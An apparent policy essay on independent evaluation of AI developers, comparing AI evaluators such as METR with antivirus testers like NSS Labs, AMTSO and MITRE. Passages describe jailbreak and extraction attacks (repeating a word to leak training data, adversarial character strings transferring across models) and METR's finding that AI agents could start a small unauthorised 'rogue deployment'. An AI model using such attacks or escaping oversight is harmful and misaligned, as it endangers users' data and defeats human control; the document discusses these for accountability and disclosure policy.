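| How fast are the models improving? | The trend in AECI scores | Key intermediate measures, and estimates of progress in algorithms |
| How much of the acceleration is due to AI? | A guess of about 80% | Reasons for thinking that AI is sustaining the faster pace |
| Will anything slow it down? | METR saw no bottleneck that would prevent further acceleration | Details of the bottlenecks it considered |
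| What will happen next? | Researchers described early signs that AI could soon make important contributions by itself | Forecasts for a future model |

The public version still included some much weaker evidence. Employees voting with emoji in informal Slack polls said, on average, that the best internal model made them about 12 times faster at their own work. METR treated this as very loose evidence. Readers who judge the report by what they can see may therefore underrate METR's case.

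But they also shouldn't assume that the missing evidence all supported the same conclusion. METR wrote that much of it had several plausible interpretations, and that both its own researchers and Anthropic's were very uncertain. Another group of experts might have interpreted it differently, but the redactions prevent them from examining it.

### How much depends on the missing evidence

The redactions limit what readers can work out from METR's estimate. Cotra, who had not seen the unredacted report, used the estimate to calculate how much AI must be speeding up the researchers themselves. Here is a simplified version of her calculation.

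Suppose that before October 2025, growth in training compute and better algorithms each contributed one unit of progress a year, or two units in total. If total progress doubles to four units and compute still contributes one, algorithms have to contribute three, which is triple what they did before. In Cotra's simple model, algorithmic progress depends equally on experiments and researchers' labour, so without more compute for experiments, it rises only with the square root of labour. To triple it, AI would have to give Anthropic the equivalent of nine times as much labour.

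| Overall progress compared with before | Algorithmic progress | Labour needed |
|---|---|---|
| 1.3 times | 1.6 times | 2.6 times |
| 2 times | 3 times | 9 times |
| 3 times | 5 times | 25 times |

None of these overall rates would have surprised METR, yet the labour needed differs almost tenfold. The calculation also assumes that AI caused all the acceleration. METR's estimates of algorithmic progress would do the most to narrow the range, because they measure the middle column directly, but Anthropic redacted them.

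### Were the redactions justified?

Brinsa reports that Sam McCandlish, an Anthropic co-founder, defended the redactions on the grounds that publishing the material could help rivals, as the company later did in a letter to a House of Commons committee. This fear is plausible, at least for the estimates of algorithmic progress, which might show rivals which kinds of research were producing results. If rapid AI development is dangerous, helping every other developer speed up would also harm the public. METR recorded Anthropic's reason without endorsing it, and wrote that readers had to rely on METR's judgement more than would be ideal.

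Anthropic broadly agrees with METR's conclusions, as White (2026) wrote in *METR’s Report on Artificial Intelligence Research and Development at Anthropic*, its letter to the committee. This is mildly reassuring, because the conclusions suggest that Anthropic is near or past a threshold in its own safety policy. But the company was preparing to sell shares, and investors may like to hear that its research is accelerating, so its agreement can't replace an outside check.

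The fear of helping rivals is a reason not to publish the evidence, but a much weaker reason to refuse to show it to anyone in confidence. Liam Byrne, who chairs the committee, made this argument in a reply that asked Anthropic for a confidential copy by 11 December (Byrne, 2026). Mowshowitz would have preferred fewer redactions but accepted them in exchange for getting the report, and suggested that the US Congress should demand the full version.

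A legislature might leak the report, and few of its members could judge the technical evidence. Anthropic could also, or instead, let a second evaluator read it under the same confidentiality terms as METR. The second evaluator would need to publish only whether it agreed and how confident it was. That would reveal almost nothing to a rival, and the public would no longer have to depend on a single organisation.

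Besides redacting parts of the report, Anthropic limited it by dropping one of the planned checks. METR was going to check how the company divided its computing power between safety and making models more capable, but Anthropic dropped this midway through the project, before METR had reached any conclusion. Dropping a check withholds more than redaction does, because an evaluator whose finding is redacted still knows the answer and can say how much it matters, while nobody outside the company learns the answer to a check that was dropped.

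METR disclosed the cancelled check, and also warned that criticising redactions could affect its future access.

### Narrow categories or anything non-public

Anthropic announced in October that it could require METR's embedded team to redact only narrow categories of information, defined in advance. Three weeks later, METR wrote that Anthropic could redact "any non-public information" from the assessment. METR described the same broad right in its review of the company's Risk Report, which it published that day.

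The two statements probably describe different agreements. The assessment began two months before Anthropic announced the embedded team, and METR describes the broad right as part of that assessment. The narrow categories would then apply to the embedded team's later reports. If so, both statements are true, but anyone who had seen only the October announcement would have expected to read far more of the evidence in November.

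It is also unclear how much difference the narrower right will make. Even a category defined in advance, such as "information that could accelerate other AI developers", can cover most of what an evaluator learns about the speed of research. Outsiders cannot judge the October terms until the embedded team publishes a report under them.

### When a deadline doesn't make publication safe

Coordinated disclosure works for ordinary software because a flaw usually becomes less dangerous with time. The vendor fixes it, customers install the fix, and after a while the details are of little use to attackers. Some findings about AI don't become less dangerous in this way.

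Suppose an evaluator gets a model to explain how to make a virus more infectious. The developer can block the questions, but the explanation remains just as dangerous in the hands of anyone who has a copy. The evaluator should therefore never publish it, even after a deadline passes. The evaluator could still put some pressure on the developer by reporting how often the model gave such answers and whether the developer had fixed the problem within 90 days.

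Commercial secrets lose value as rivals make the same discoveries or move on to other methods, so developers and evaluators could give the redactions that protect them an expiry date. If METR could publish most of the missing evidence in 18 months, the evidence would come too late to influence today's decisions about Anthropic. But readers could check whether METR had judged it well, and so decide how far to trust METR's next report.

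Other flaws have no complete fix. In 2023 Milad Nasr, Nicholas Carlini and colleagues found that asking ChatGPT to repeat one word forever sometimes made it print passages from its training data, including people's contact details. They told OpenAI in August and published in November, after the usual 90-day wait. A developer can block such requests, but the model still contains the memorised text, and a different request may extract it.

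Removing such a weakness may require new training, which can take longer than 90 days and cause other problems. If the developer has published the model's weights, it can't update the copies people have already downloaded. A deadline is still useful, because customers can stop trusting the model with certain tasks even if nobody can repair it. But the researchers should be more careful about publishing the method than with a flaw that customers can fix by installing an update.

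### Flaws that several developers share

Models from different developers often have the same weaknesses, partly because the companies use similar data and training methods. In July 2023, Andy Zou and colleagues used models with public weights to find strings of apparently meaningless characters that made the models answer harmful requests. The same strings worked, to varying degrees, on ChatGPT, Google's Bard and Anthropic's Claude. If the researchers had told only one company, it could have protected its model while the others remained exposed.

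Software vendors have dealt with shared flaws before. In 2008 Dan Kaminsky discovered a serious weakness in the domain name system, which translates website names into numerical addresses. The weakness affected products from many vendors, who worked on fixes in secret with help from CERT/CC and released them together on 8 July. Kaminsky had planned to explain the flaw about a month later to give customers time to install the fixes, but the details leaked within two weeks.

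*In-House Evaluation Is Not Enough* (2025), by Shayne Longpre and colleagues, proposed similar coordination for AI. It recommended a standard form for reporting flaws, so that developers could understand and reproduce what outsiders found. Developers would run programmes to receive these reports, with a safe harbour like the one Longpre had proposed in 2024. A shared centre would pass each report to all the developers it might concern, so researchers would no longer have to guess which companies had the same problem or find the right person at each one.

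The centre would have to be careful about how much it sent, because the risk of a leak rises with the number of recipients. If each of 20 developers had a 2% chance of leaking a report before the deadline, the chance of at least one leak would be 1 − 0.98²⁰, or about 33%. The centre could reduce this risk by first sending every developer a harmless version of the test, then sending the full method only to those whose models failed it.

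The centre could not privately reach everyone who runs a model with public weights, or every company that has built a product on someone else's model. Those it couldn't reach would have to learn about the flaw from a public warning, which the centre could publish when the main developers release their fixes.

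## When the company under test fights back

Even with an agreement about publication, a vendor that expects a bad report may sue the tester, cut off access to the product or refuse to take part. The American laboratory NSS Labs faced all three between 2017 and its closure in 2020, and its own mistakes strengthened its opponents' case.

### CrowdStrike's attempt to stop a report

In April 2016 the security vendor CrowdStrike hired NSS to test its endpoint product, Falcon, privately. CrowdStrike was unhappy with the work and complained, for example, that NSS had counted legitimate programs such as Skype as malicious, according to Dark Reading's *NSS Labs Admits Its Test of CrowdStrike Falcon Was 'Inaccurate'* (2019). In January 2017, while the companies were discussing a third round of private tests, NSS said that it would also test Falcon publicly.

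CrowdStrike declined to take part in NSS Labs' test. NSS replied that vendors could not opt out of testing if their product was good enough to sell. According to SecurityWeek's *CrowdStrike Vs NSS Labs, Round 2*, CrowdStrike blocked NSS from buying Falcon, so NSS got it through another company. CrowdStrike then disconnected that copy from its cloud servers before NSS had finished testing.

On Friday 10 February, CrowdStrike asked a federal court in Delaware to stop NSS from presenting the results at a large security conference the following Tuesday. The judge refused on Monday and explained why in *CrowdStrike, Inc. v. NSS Labs, Inc* (2017). The contract for the private test barred NSS from using confidential information from that test in a public one, but he was not convinced that NSS had done so. If the company that supplied Falcon had broken its own contract with CrowdStrike, an order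 could no longer prevent that. He also read the report and found no trade secrets in it.

The judge then compared the harm to each side. CrowdStrike could answer a wrong result in public, and buyers would learn from the argument how much to trust NSS. A wrongful ban on publication would be harder to repair, because by the time NSS had overturned it, few people would want to read about an old version of the software. He agreed with NSS that its business would be in danger if vendors could block the publication of any test they disliked.

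Testers can take some comfort from this ruling, but it was only about whether to block the report before a trial. The judge described NSS's data as "likely true", and NSS later admitted that this was too generous.

NSS published its report on 14 February. Falcon came 12th out of 13 with a score of 74.17%, while three similar products scored above 99%. NSS rated Falcon "caution", the lowest of its three grades. The full report cost $2,500, according to the Orange County Business Journal's *CrowdStrike’s Effort to Block Industry Report Fails*.

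The lawsuit continued, and it hindered the public argument the judge had recommended. NSS's chief executive, Vikram Phatak, told CyberScoop that the suit had "the effect of keeping us from debating the facts publicly". NSS did publish a detailed reply in March, but a company with a case pending has to be careful about what it admits, even when it has found a mistake.

### What NSS got wrong

The companies settled in May 2019. NSS withdrew the Falcon results, which had stood for 27 months, apologised and said that the product "was not properly configured with prevention capabilities enabled". With these off, a security product can recognise an attack and still let it through.

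The terms of the settlement are secret, so outsiders can't tell how much of this statement NSS would have written freely. A lawsuit can force a tester to retract a correct result as well as a wrong one. But NSS named a specific technical fault, which is more convincing than a general apology.

The unfinished test was a separate problem. NSS said it had not given Falcon zero for the parts it could not run, and that the attacks Falcon had already missed would still have counted as misses. But it conceded that the final rating "may have been different" if Falcon had completed the test, in a passage quoted by Security Admin (NetSec) (2017) in *Crowdstrike fails NSS Advanced Endpoint Protection Group Test...yes or no?*, a post on a security mailing list. NSS should therefore not have given a rating.

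The tester could have published a range instead. Suppose the full test had 200 attacks, and Falcon had stopped 89 of the first 120, or 74%, when CrowdStrike disconnected it. Its final score would have been 44.5% if it had missed the remaining 80, and 84.5%, still well below its rivals, if it had stopped them all. Reporting the range would also give vendors less reason to disconnect a product that is doing badly, since its misses would still count. But no calculation can correct the results of a test that used the wrong settings.

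### The suit against the vendors

In September 2018 NSS filed its own lawsuit against CrowdStrike, two other vendors (Symantec and ESET), and the Anti-Malware Testing Standards Organization (AMTSO), whose members include vendors and testers. That May, AMTSO had adopted a voluntary standard under which testers tell vendors their plans in advance. NSS alleged that the vendors had agreed to boycott any tester that did not follow the standard and to use their licences to prevent comparative tests.

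NSS objected that a vendor with advance notice could prepare its product for the test. It also said it was losing money, because customers paid less for a report that left out some of the major products. Dark Reading's *NSS Labs Files Antitrust Suit Against Symantec, CrowdStrike, ESET, AMTSO* reported that, according to the complaint, AV-Comparatives and AV-TEST had also spoken out against the standard.

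The defendants denied NSS's allegations. CrowdStrike called NSS a "pay-to-play testing organization" that obtained products by fraud. AMTSO said that NSS was itself a member and that an NSS employee had belonged to the group that wrote the standard, SecurityWeek reported. NSS had argued in its complaint that vendors could easily outvote testers. AMTSO admitted that it had about three times as many vendors as testers but said this reflected the market, according to the National Law Review.

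That imbalance mattered to the US government because American law treats standards bodies more leniently in such cases if no single group dominates them. In its *Statement of Interest of the United States* (2019), the Department of Justice urged the court not to presume that AMTSO qualified for this leniency. The department did not say that a boycott had taken place.

In August 2019 the court dismissed NSS's complaint but allowed it to file an amended one. At this stage a judge decides only whether the complaint alleges enough facts to make a violation of the law plausible. The US District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order Granting Motions to Dismiss with Leave to Amend* (2019) lists the complaint's problems. ESET had voted against the standard, which a member of a conspiracy to impose it would be unlikely to do. NSS was still testing without giving notice, so the standard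 itself had not stopped it. NSS also had not said whether Symantec and ESET made up 1% or 100% of its potential customers among vendors, so the judge could not tell whether a boycott by them would matter.

NSS dropped the suit in December "without prejudice", so it could have sued again. NSS said AMTSO had become fairer. An AMTSO board member called the suit "disruptive, expensive, and without merit", according to TechTarget's *NSS Labs drops antitrust suit against AMTSO, Symantec and ESET*.

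The two lawsuits produced many accusations and very few findings.

| Accusation | Who made it | What came of it |
|---|---|---|
| NSS obtained Falcon unlawfully | CrowdStrike | The companies settled before any verdict |
| NSS was about to reveal trade secrets | CrowdStrike | The judge found none in the report |
| The Falcon results were wrong | CrowdStrike | NSS admitted it in the settlement |
| NSS never published all the corrections it had promised | ESET, in a blog post | No court considered it |
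| Vendors boycotted NSS | NSS | The judge found too few facts, and NSS gave up |
| AMTSO joined the boycott | NSS | The judge found no facts to support it |

### Why NSS closed

On 15 October 2020, NSS's new chief executive, Jason Brvenik, told his staff on a conference call that the company was closing that day. More than 40 people lost their jobs. On its website, NSS blamed the pandemic.

Few people who knew the company believed this. Its founder, Bob Walder, noted that testers can work remotely. Phatak, who had left in 2018, blamed trouble at Consecutive, the private equity firm that had quietly bought NSS a year before the shutdown. He also regretted taking venture capital to build a monitoring product that never sold well. Another former employee said that vendors had begun to find the tests unreliable, which hurt NSS because most of its revenue came from vendors. All three accounts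 are in Dark Reading's *NSS Labs Abrupt Shutdown Leaves Many Unanswered Questions* (2020).

NSS presented itself as a company that served buyers. It charged nothing for its public group tests and sold the reports, but it also sold private tests to the vendors it rated. When vendors fell out with NSS, they could take that income away.

The lawsuits probably worsened NSS's financial trouble. In TechTarget's *NSS Labs ceases operations amid financial turmoil* (2020), former employees said that NSS had been running out of cash before the pandemic. They also said that the antitrust suit was close to unwinnable and must have been expensive, though they did not know how much it had cost. This is not enough to conclude that the vendors destroyed NSS, but a tester with an unsuccessful product and no reserves could not afford to fight several of them at once.

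### Vendors that simply leave

Refusing to take part is cheaper than a lawsuit and attracts less attention. MITRE's evaluations are especially vulnerable to refusals. Participation is voluntary, MITRE announces the attackers in advance, and vendors can adjust their products during the test. The evaluations had 30 participants in 2022, 29 in 2023, 19 in 2024 and 11 in 2025, according to Techzine's *Why did so many security vendors abandon MITRE’s stresstest?* (2025).

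Microsoft announced in June 2025 that it would not take part in MITRE's evaluation that year. SentinelOne and Palo Alto Networks followed on the same day in September. All three said they wanted to concentrate on their products, and none publicly accused MITRE of unfairness. Palo Alto Networks added that it had detected 100% of the attack techniques in each of the previous two rounds. A vendor with a perfect score can't improve on it in another round and could easily do worse.

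MITRE accepted part of the blame. Its chief technology officer, Charles Clancy, told Infosecurity Magazine (*Major Cyber Threat Detection Vendors Pull Out of MITRE Evaluations Test*, 2025) that the team tried to make the test harder each year and might have gone too far. MITRE had also let its annual forum with vendors lapse, and Clancy promised to revive it for 2026. An engineering director at CrowdStrike, which stayed in the test, said more bluntly that the evaluations had turned into "vendor theater".

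The 2024 test had faults. MITRE added a lot of harmless activity to see whether products could tell it from an attack, and some vendors responded by setting their products to raise an alert for nearly everything, which would have overwhelmed a customer's security staff. A product that missed one step of the attack sometimes also lost credit for the next.

Withdrawals distort the results that remain. According to Techzine, about two thirds of the participants in 2024 detected less than half of the attacks, whereas the average in 2025 was almost 100%. If six of 19 vendors score 95% and the other 13 score 40%, the average is 57%. If the 13 stay away the next year, the average rises to 95% although no product has improved. Some strong vendors also left, and the test changed, so withdrawals by weak vendors can't explain the whole rise. MITRE could at least publish, next to the results, a list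 of earlier participants that declined to take part.

NSS tested vendors' products even when the vendors were reluctant, and ended up in court. MITRE asked vendors for their consent and lost many of them. A tester probably needs both a good working relationship with vendors and a way to test their products if that relationship fails.

### A procedure for disputes

CrowdStrike might well have fought any bad score. But NSS could have taken away its best arguments by following a fixed procedure:

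1. Give notice. The tester names the product, the version, the dates and the general types of attack. It keeps the exact attacks secret, which meets NSS's reasonable objection that vendors could prepare for them.
2. Agree on the configuration. The vendor confirms in writing that the settings are the ones customers normally use. Before the test, the tester runs an attack that the product is known to block. If NSS had done this with Falcon, it might have found the wrong setting within minutes.
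3. Decide in advance what happens if the test stops early. The tester might publish a range without a rating, and say who stopped the test.
4. Show the vendor the evidence for each failure and set a deadline for its reply, such as two weeks.
5. Publish on the announced date and print the vendor's comment beside the result. If the vendor has not replied, the report mentions this and comes out anyway.
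6. Correct mistakes in public. The correction gives the date, the old figure, the new figure and the reason. If a mistake could change the rating, the tester withdraws the rating at once, without waiting for a court case to end.

If the vendor refuses to cooperate, the tester can use the settings recommended in the vendor's own documentation and tell readers so.

A vendor can abuse this procedure, because advance notice gives it time to sue. CrowdStrike sued four days before the conference. Still, a signed record of the settings helps the tester in court. Jepsen already follows much of this procedure by letting clients read drafts and suggest explanations but not change results.

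### Why AI evaluators have more to lose

NSS lost access to one product out of 13. METR's pilot in early 2026 covered unreleased models from only four developers, so losing one developer would have cut its coverage by a quarter. An evaluator also can't get an unreleased model through a reseller, which is how NSS got Falcon.

Even that route only partly worked, because Falcon relied on CrowdStrike's servers and CrowdStrike could switch off a copy it had never given to NSS. AI developers can end most tests of their models just as easily.

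An AI developer therefore seldom needs to sue. It can leave an evaluator out of the next project and cite "resources", as the vendors that left MITRE's evaluations did, and outsiders would have trouble proving that the real reason was different.

Developers can also pressure employees who talk to evaluators. AI evaluators often depend on such employees, but security laboratories rarely do, because they can see for themselves whether a product blocks an attack.

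### The dismissals at OpenAI

On 1 October 2026 the Wall Street Journal reported that OpenAI had fired three safety researchers, Tomek Korbak, Jasmine Wang and Mikita Balesni. They had allegedly shared confidential information with an outside AI safety organisation (Sinkewicz, 2026, *OpenAI fires 3 safety researchers accused of sharing confidential company information*).

The researchers then published a letter to OpenAI's safety oversight bodies. ABC News' *OpenAI fires 3 safety researchers in dispute over AI risks* (2026) includes both sides' accounts. Korbak said the company told him he was fired for how he communicated with METR. OpenAI had brought in METR to investigate the Hugging Face break-in, and Korbak said that talking to METR was his job. Balesni had been working with other companies to keep AI systems monitorable. According to the letter, he carefully removed sensitive details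 before sharing anything. He believed that OpenAI had fired the three for putting safety ahead of its short-term interests.

OpenAI said an investigation had found that the three broke "clear policies on handling sensitive information". It denied that the dismissals were related to safety concerns or speaking out, but did not say what the three had shared or which policy they had broken.

Outsiders can't tell from this evidence who is right. A company may have good reason to dismiss someone who passes on secrets, even to an evaluator it has hired, since an investigation into one incident doesn't entitle the evaluator to everything. But a company that wanted to punish people for being too open with METR could give the same explanation. To tell these cases apart, an independent reviewer would have to read what the researchers sent and the policy, and check whether OpenAI had tolerated similar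 messages from other employees.

The dismissals could discourage other employees in either case. The three researchers said they feared that OpenAI's statements had already damaged its culture of open disagreement. Employees who don't know what their dismissed colleagues did wrong can't tell what is still allowed, so their safest choice is to say nothing to evaluators. The following month, OpenAI agreed terms with Apollo Research that set clearer but narrow limits, allowing free conversation only with employees on an approved list.

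The law offers such employees only limited help. California's law on frontier AI, as passed in 2025, protects certain safety staff who report catastrophic risks to the authorities or to colleagues with the power to act, but it doesn't protect them for telling a private evaluator.

A developer could reduce the uncertainty by giving its staff a written list of what they may tell each evaluator and naming someone who must answer questions about the list within a day. Evaluators can also protect their sources. If METR asks ten employees the same question and reports only the overall answer, the company will find it harder to work out who said what.

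### Protection against retaliation

Two weeks before the news of the dismissals, the AI Evaluator Forum published its letter on the minimum conditions for embedded evaluators. One condition is protection from retaliation when evaluators reach conclusions "unflattering" to the company. The signatories ask for reasonable protection against retaliatory lawsuits and for funding arrangements that assure evaluators that their money will continue after an unwelcome finding.

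The letter doesn't specify how the funding would work. A developer could pay the whole fee into an account held by a third party before the evaluation starts. This would protect the current project but not the next one. Evaluators that take no money from developers need less of this protection, though a donor could also dislike their findings.

A complete ban on lawsuits would go too far, because a careless test can do a company serious harm. The letter avoids this by protecting evaluators who choose "reasonable evaluation methods". Under such a rule, NSS could have defended its decision to test Falcon without permission, but would have had trouble defending a test run with its blocking features turned off. Someone would still have to judge what was reasonable, preferably without two years of litigation.

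A more serious gap is that the letter's clause on retaliation protects only evaluators, even though the letter asks developers to allow candid private conversations between evaluators and staff. The dispute at OpenAI suggests that employees need that protection at least as much.

Developers' own public statements make it harder for them to retaliate. The letter cites public calls for embedded evaluators by the heads of Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Microsoft, and by Elon Musk. If one of these companies expelled an evaluator after a harsh report, it would have to explain why it had changed its mind. But this pressure is strongest when a company acts alone. When several vendors left MITRE in the same year, people questioned the test more than the individual vendors.

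Having several evaluators in each company also helps. If each has a 30% chance of softening a serious finding under pressure, and four decide independently, the chance that all four soften it is 0.3⁴, or less than 1%. The real figure would be higher because AI evaluators often share funders and friends, and because the calculation assumes that all four examine the same question, while OpenAI's four evaluators mostly examine different ones.

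A vendor tested by several labs can also quote whichever result is most favorable. When NSS gave CrowdStrike's Falcon a bad score, the company told customers to rely on AV-Comparatives and SE Labs, which had certified the product. As a partial remedy, the letter proposes letting evaluators say publicly how their conclusions differ.

Lawmakers can also make retaliation harder. California has passed laws on AI evaluators, and a House of Commons committee has asked Anthropic for METR's unredacted report. If politicians are waiting for an evaluator's next report, the developer can't drop the evaluator quietly. But lawmakers have not yet given evaluators a legal right to remain.

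### How to notice a tester giving way

NSS gave a clear warning sign in its 2019 group test of endpoint products, when it removed the names of vendors with low scores and "caution" ratings. Brvenik called this approach "promote, not demote". Buyers could still see which products had done well, but a customer who owned one of the others could no longer tell whether it had failed badly or had never been tested.

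Most signs are less obvious. A reader can compare a tester's reports over several years to see whether it still publishes failures. If every product passes, either the products have improved or the test has become too easy, and attacks on real customers may show which. The reader can also compare the announced plan with the final report, since checks that disappear without explanation could be the ones the vendor disliked. METR handled this well when it told readers about the check Anthropic had dropped.

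The wording of conclusions can also change. If an evaluator calls a risk "significant" in one report and "worth monitoring" in the next, readers should look for new evidence that justifies the change. That check is easier if evaluators define their terms once and use the same definitions for every developer.

A retraction is harder to interpret, because the tester may be correcting a mistake or may have been frightened into withdrawing good work. Readers should look for a technical reason and for data that would let someone else check it. They should be more suspicious if the tester gives no reason or if the retraction comes with a secret settlement. NSS gave a believable reason, but its retraction was part of such a settlement.

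Evaluators could also include a standard statement in every report that the developer had neither asked them to change a conclusion nor threatened to end their access. An evaluator that could no longer truthfully say this would leave the statement out. Readers would notice the omission even if a confidentiality agreement prevented the evaluator from explaining it.

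## Agreeing on common rules for testers

A tester and a vendor can argue for years about whether a test was fair if they never agreed on what fairness required. Antivirus testers and vendors have had written rules since May 2018, when AMTSO adopted a standard that vendors helped to write. AI evaluators published AEF-1, a set of rules they wrote themselves, in December 2025.

### A test under AMTSO's rules

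AMTSO published general principles in 2008 but later decided they were too loose to improve testing worldwide. Its *Testing Protocol Standard for the Testing of Anti-Malware Solutions* (version 1.2, 2019) is much more specific about who has to do what, and when.

The tester first writes a test plan that gives the purpose of the test, the types of threat, the versions and settings of the products, the scoring method and some information about the malware's source. The tester has to notify all the vendors at least five business days before the test. AMTSO counts only Monday to Thursday as business days, so the minimum is a little over a week. A vendor can ask to be left out, but the tester can refuse unless the plan offered that choice.

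Each vendor then decides whether to become a "participant", which costs nothing extra. Participants must tell the tester about any feature that prevents accurate testing and any important difference between the tested product and the one customers get. AMTSO calls a product made specially to do well in tests a "golden sample". This rule would have required Qihoo 360 to disclose its special settings, though a company willing to cheat might also sign a false statement.

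In return, participants can check that the tester has configured their product correctly. They can also publish a comment about the result on AMTSO's website, and the tester can reply once. The tester can still include a product whose vendor declines to participate, but that vendor can comment only on its reasons for declining.

NSS Labs might have avoided its worst mistakes in testing CrowdStrike's Falcon by following these rules. Checking the settings would probably have revealed that Falcon's blocking features were off. It is also unfair under the standard to publish results from an unfinished test without clearly saying that the test is unfinished. If a product's detection rate drops from 90% to 0% in a month, the tester has to contact the vendor before calling the product defective.

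But the standard would not have stopped CrowdStrike from disconnecting Falcon. Only participants promise not to interfere with products a tester has legally obtained, and CrowdStrike had refused to take part.

When the test is over, the tester publishes a detailed method and explains who paid for the test, how it got the products and what other services it sells to vendors. AMTSO then checks whether the tester followed the standard, and posts the outcome. It aims to finish within two business days after all disputes and comments close. If someone accuses a compliant tester of improper behaviour, AMTSO has promised to defend the test publicly.

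Testers don't have to use the standard. In a leaflet from AMTSO, Simon Edwards says that all of SE Labs' endpoint tests have complied with it since the start of 2018. But in the same leaflet, Paul Walker of the security vendor McAfee says that "many tests" still take place outside it.

### What compliance does not guarantee

AMTSO warns on the first page of its rules that they do not guarantee accurate test results. The rules mostly govern how testers and vendors behave and what they disclose. A tester would probably comply if it announced a test of 20 attacks, explained why it chose them and treated every vendor equally. Yet a product that blocks only 90% of such attacks would have a 12% chance of a perfect score. Two days is too short to repeat a large test, so AMTSO could hardly find a subtler weakness in that time.

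The rules on disputes are also weak. Testers can refuse all disputes from vendors, or accept them only from clients who pay for extra services. Suppose two products each block 395 of 400 attacks, but the laboratory wrongly records three more misses for each, so both score 98%. If only one vendor has paid for the right to dispute, its score rises to almost 99% and the other's stays at 98%. The tester must disclose the unequal treatment next to the scores, but readers still can't tell what the second product should have scored. A tester that wants accurate results should let every vendor dispute them free of charge.

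Another gap is that AMTSO removes the notice and the plan from its website if a tester withdraws from the compliance process and doesn't publish the test. There are innocent reasons to abandon a test, and a permanent notice might start rumours about the products. But if AMTSO kept the notices, readers could see whether a tester often abandoned tests.

### Should vendors write the rules?

Ten of the 15 people in the working group for version 1.2 came from security vendors, and only two came from testing laboratories, AV-Comparatives and SE Labs. A reader could reasonably object that companies should not write the rules for testing their own products, especially as AMTSO has about three times as many vendors as testers.

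AMTSO assumes that tests are more likely to be fair if testers and vendors talk to each other. This is plausible, because vendors know the right settings and can often spot mistakes. Vendors are also more likely to supply their products for tests whose rules they have accepted, as MITRE learned when many of them left its evaluations.

The standard also favours vendors less than its list of authors might suggest. It gives them no veto over results, no automatic right to leave a test and no chance to see the malware before their competitors do. They mainly gained advance notice, which NSS Labs opposed. SE Labs and AV-Comparatives helped write the standard, so at least some serious testers must have found it tolerable.

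A vendor majority could become more of a problem when AMTSO changes the rules. AMTSO reviews the standard on a rolling six-month schedule and accepts suggestions from anyone, but its members vote on new versions. If three quarters of the members are vendors, a simple majority could pass a rule that every tester opposes. AMTSO could prevent this by requiring separate majorities of vendors and testers.

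### The rules that AI evaluators wrote

The AI Evaluator Forum published AEF-1, whose full title is "Minimum Operating Conditions for Independent Third Party AI Evaluations". The forum's founding members include METR, Transluce, SecureBio and the RAND Corporation, according to *The AI Evaluation Ecosystem* (2026). None of the founding members develops frontier models. The European Union's AI Office has endorsed AEF-1's main provisions.

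*Who Can Evaluate AI Independently?* (Adan, Wiaterek and colleagues, 2026) summarises what an evaluator needs under AEF-1. The evaluator must at least be able to send the model any questions it likes, and ideally it can also examine the model's internals. It needs enough computing power to explore unexpected results and enough time to be thorough. It must also decide for itself what to test, which methods to use and how to present the results. Other clauses cover conflicts of interest and the developer's control over the evaluator.

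| | AMTSO's standard | AEF-1 |
|---|---|---|
| Getting the product | Testers can usually buy it, and participants must not interfere | The evaluator needs at least open-ended queries to the model |
| The vendor's influence | Participants can check settings and comment in public | The developer must not control the evaluator, its methods or how it presents the results |
| Money | The tester says who paid and what else it sells | The developer must not control the evaluator financially |
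| Conflicts of interest | Testers and participating vendors disclose them | The evaluator discloses them |
| Compliance | AMTSO checks | The evaluator fills in a checklist |

Many of these differences come from the products. Antivirus testers can get the software without the vendor's help, so vendors want protection from careless tests. AI evaluators often can't begin without the developer, and they want protection from developers that give them too little time and a slow connection. But AI developers also have a legitimate interest in accurate tests. AEF-1 could borrow AMTSO's rule that a vendor can check the test settings and attach a public comment, since neither checking nor commenting would let a developer change a finding.

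The AI Evaluator Forum's letter of September 2026 gives three examples of early adoption: Transluce's evaluation of how models respond to mental health problems, METR's Frontier Risk Report, and SecureBio's principles for its AI work. All three organisations founded the Forum, and METR's *November 2025 progress report* (2025) says that METR staff contributed to AEF-1. Adoption by an evaluator that had no part in writing the standard, or by a developer that disliked it, would be a better test.

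### The checklist applied to two METR evaluations

In early 2026 METR investigated whether AI agents used inside Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI could start a "rogue deployment", a group of agents running without anyone's knowledge or permission. In its Frontier Risk Report, METR concluded that the agents could plausibly start a small one but could not make it highly robust. In September METR published a much smaller evaluation of how well Claude Mythos 5.1 could do AI research. The two projects look quite different when judged against AEF-1's main conditions.

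| Condition | Frontier Risk Report | Claude Mythos 5.1 |
|---|---|---|
| Access | Met: each company's most capable internal models, with raw chains of thought | Minimum met: an API with visible reasoning |
| Time | Arguable: a window of four weeks for four companies | Doubtful: ten business days |
| No financial control | Met: METR refuses developers' money | Met: the work was unpaid |
| Choice of methods | Met: METR's own tests, plus information from the companies | Partly met: a few tests by METR, but mainly information from Anthropic, including scores on 212 benchmarks |
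| Control over the text | Mostly met: the companies could redact their non-public information but not veto the report | Not met: Anthropic could edit METR's summary, which METR then approved |

These are an outsider's answers, based on METR's own descriptions of the work. METR called the Mythos 5.1 evaluation preliminary and put a note about its independence at the top, so it did not present the two as equal. A reader who saw only "evaluated by METR" in an advertisement would have missed the difference, which the checklist makes easy to find.

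Even the Frontier Risk Report had weaknesses that are hard to show in a table. Until a company approved the use of its non-public information, it could withdraw without METR disclosing it. METR also removed some interesting supporting details at the companies' request and noted redactions only if it considered them highly relevant to its conclusions. It sometimes left out unflattering claims that were neither solidly defensible nor especially relevant, and it tried not to invite comparisons between the companies.

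METR disclosed all this and said it had not designed the pilot to provide robust accountability. It may have had to let companies leave silently to persuade four competitors to join. But if companies with poor safeguards leave, the report will describe only the better ones. AMTSO encourages testers to decide in advance when a vendor can drop out and whether the public will hear about it. METR could set a date after which it will name any company that leaves.

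### Bak-Coleman's objections

On 3 December 2026 Joe Bak-Coleman, who had already criticised the Forum's members for their ties to the AI industry, published a detailed attack on AEF-1. He complained that it is 19 pages long, while the medical journal editors' conflict-of-interest policy is about one page. The comparison is a little unfair, because AEF-1 also covers access, time and methods. His objections to particular clauses are more serious.

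**Past and future jobs.** According to Bak-Coleman, the checklist asks whether the evaluation's staff "simultaneously work for" the developer or its direct competitors. Someone who left OpenAI last month, or who hopes to join it next month, can truthfully answer no. Tom Cunningham moved from OpenAI to METR and helped with the Frontier Risk Report, which covered OpenAI, but the report's checklist doesn't mention his old job. The journal PNAS, by contrast, treats interests from the previous 48 months as relevant.

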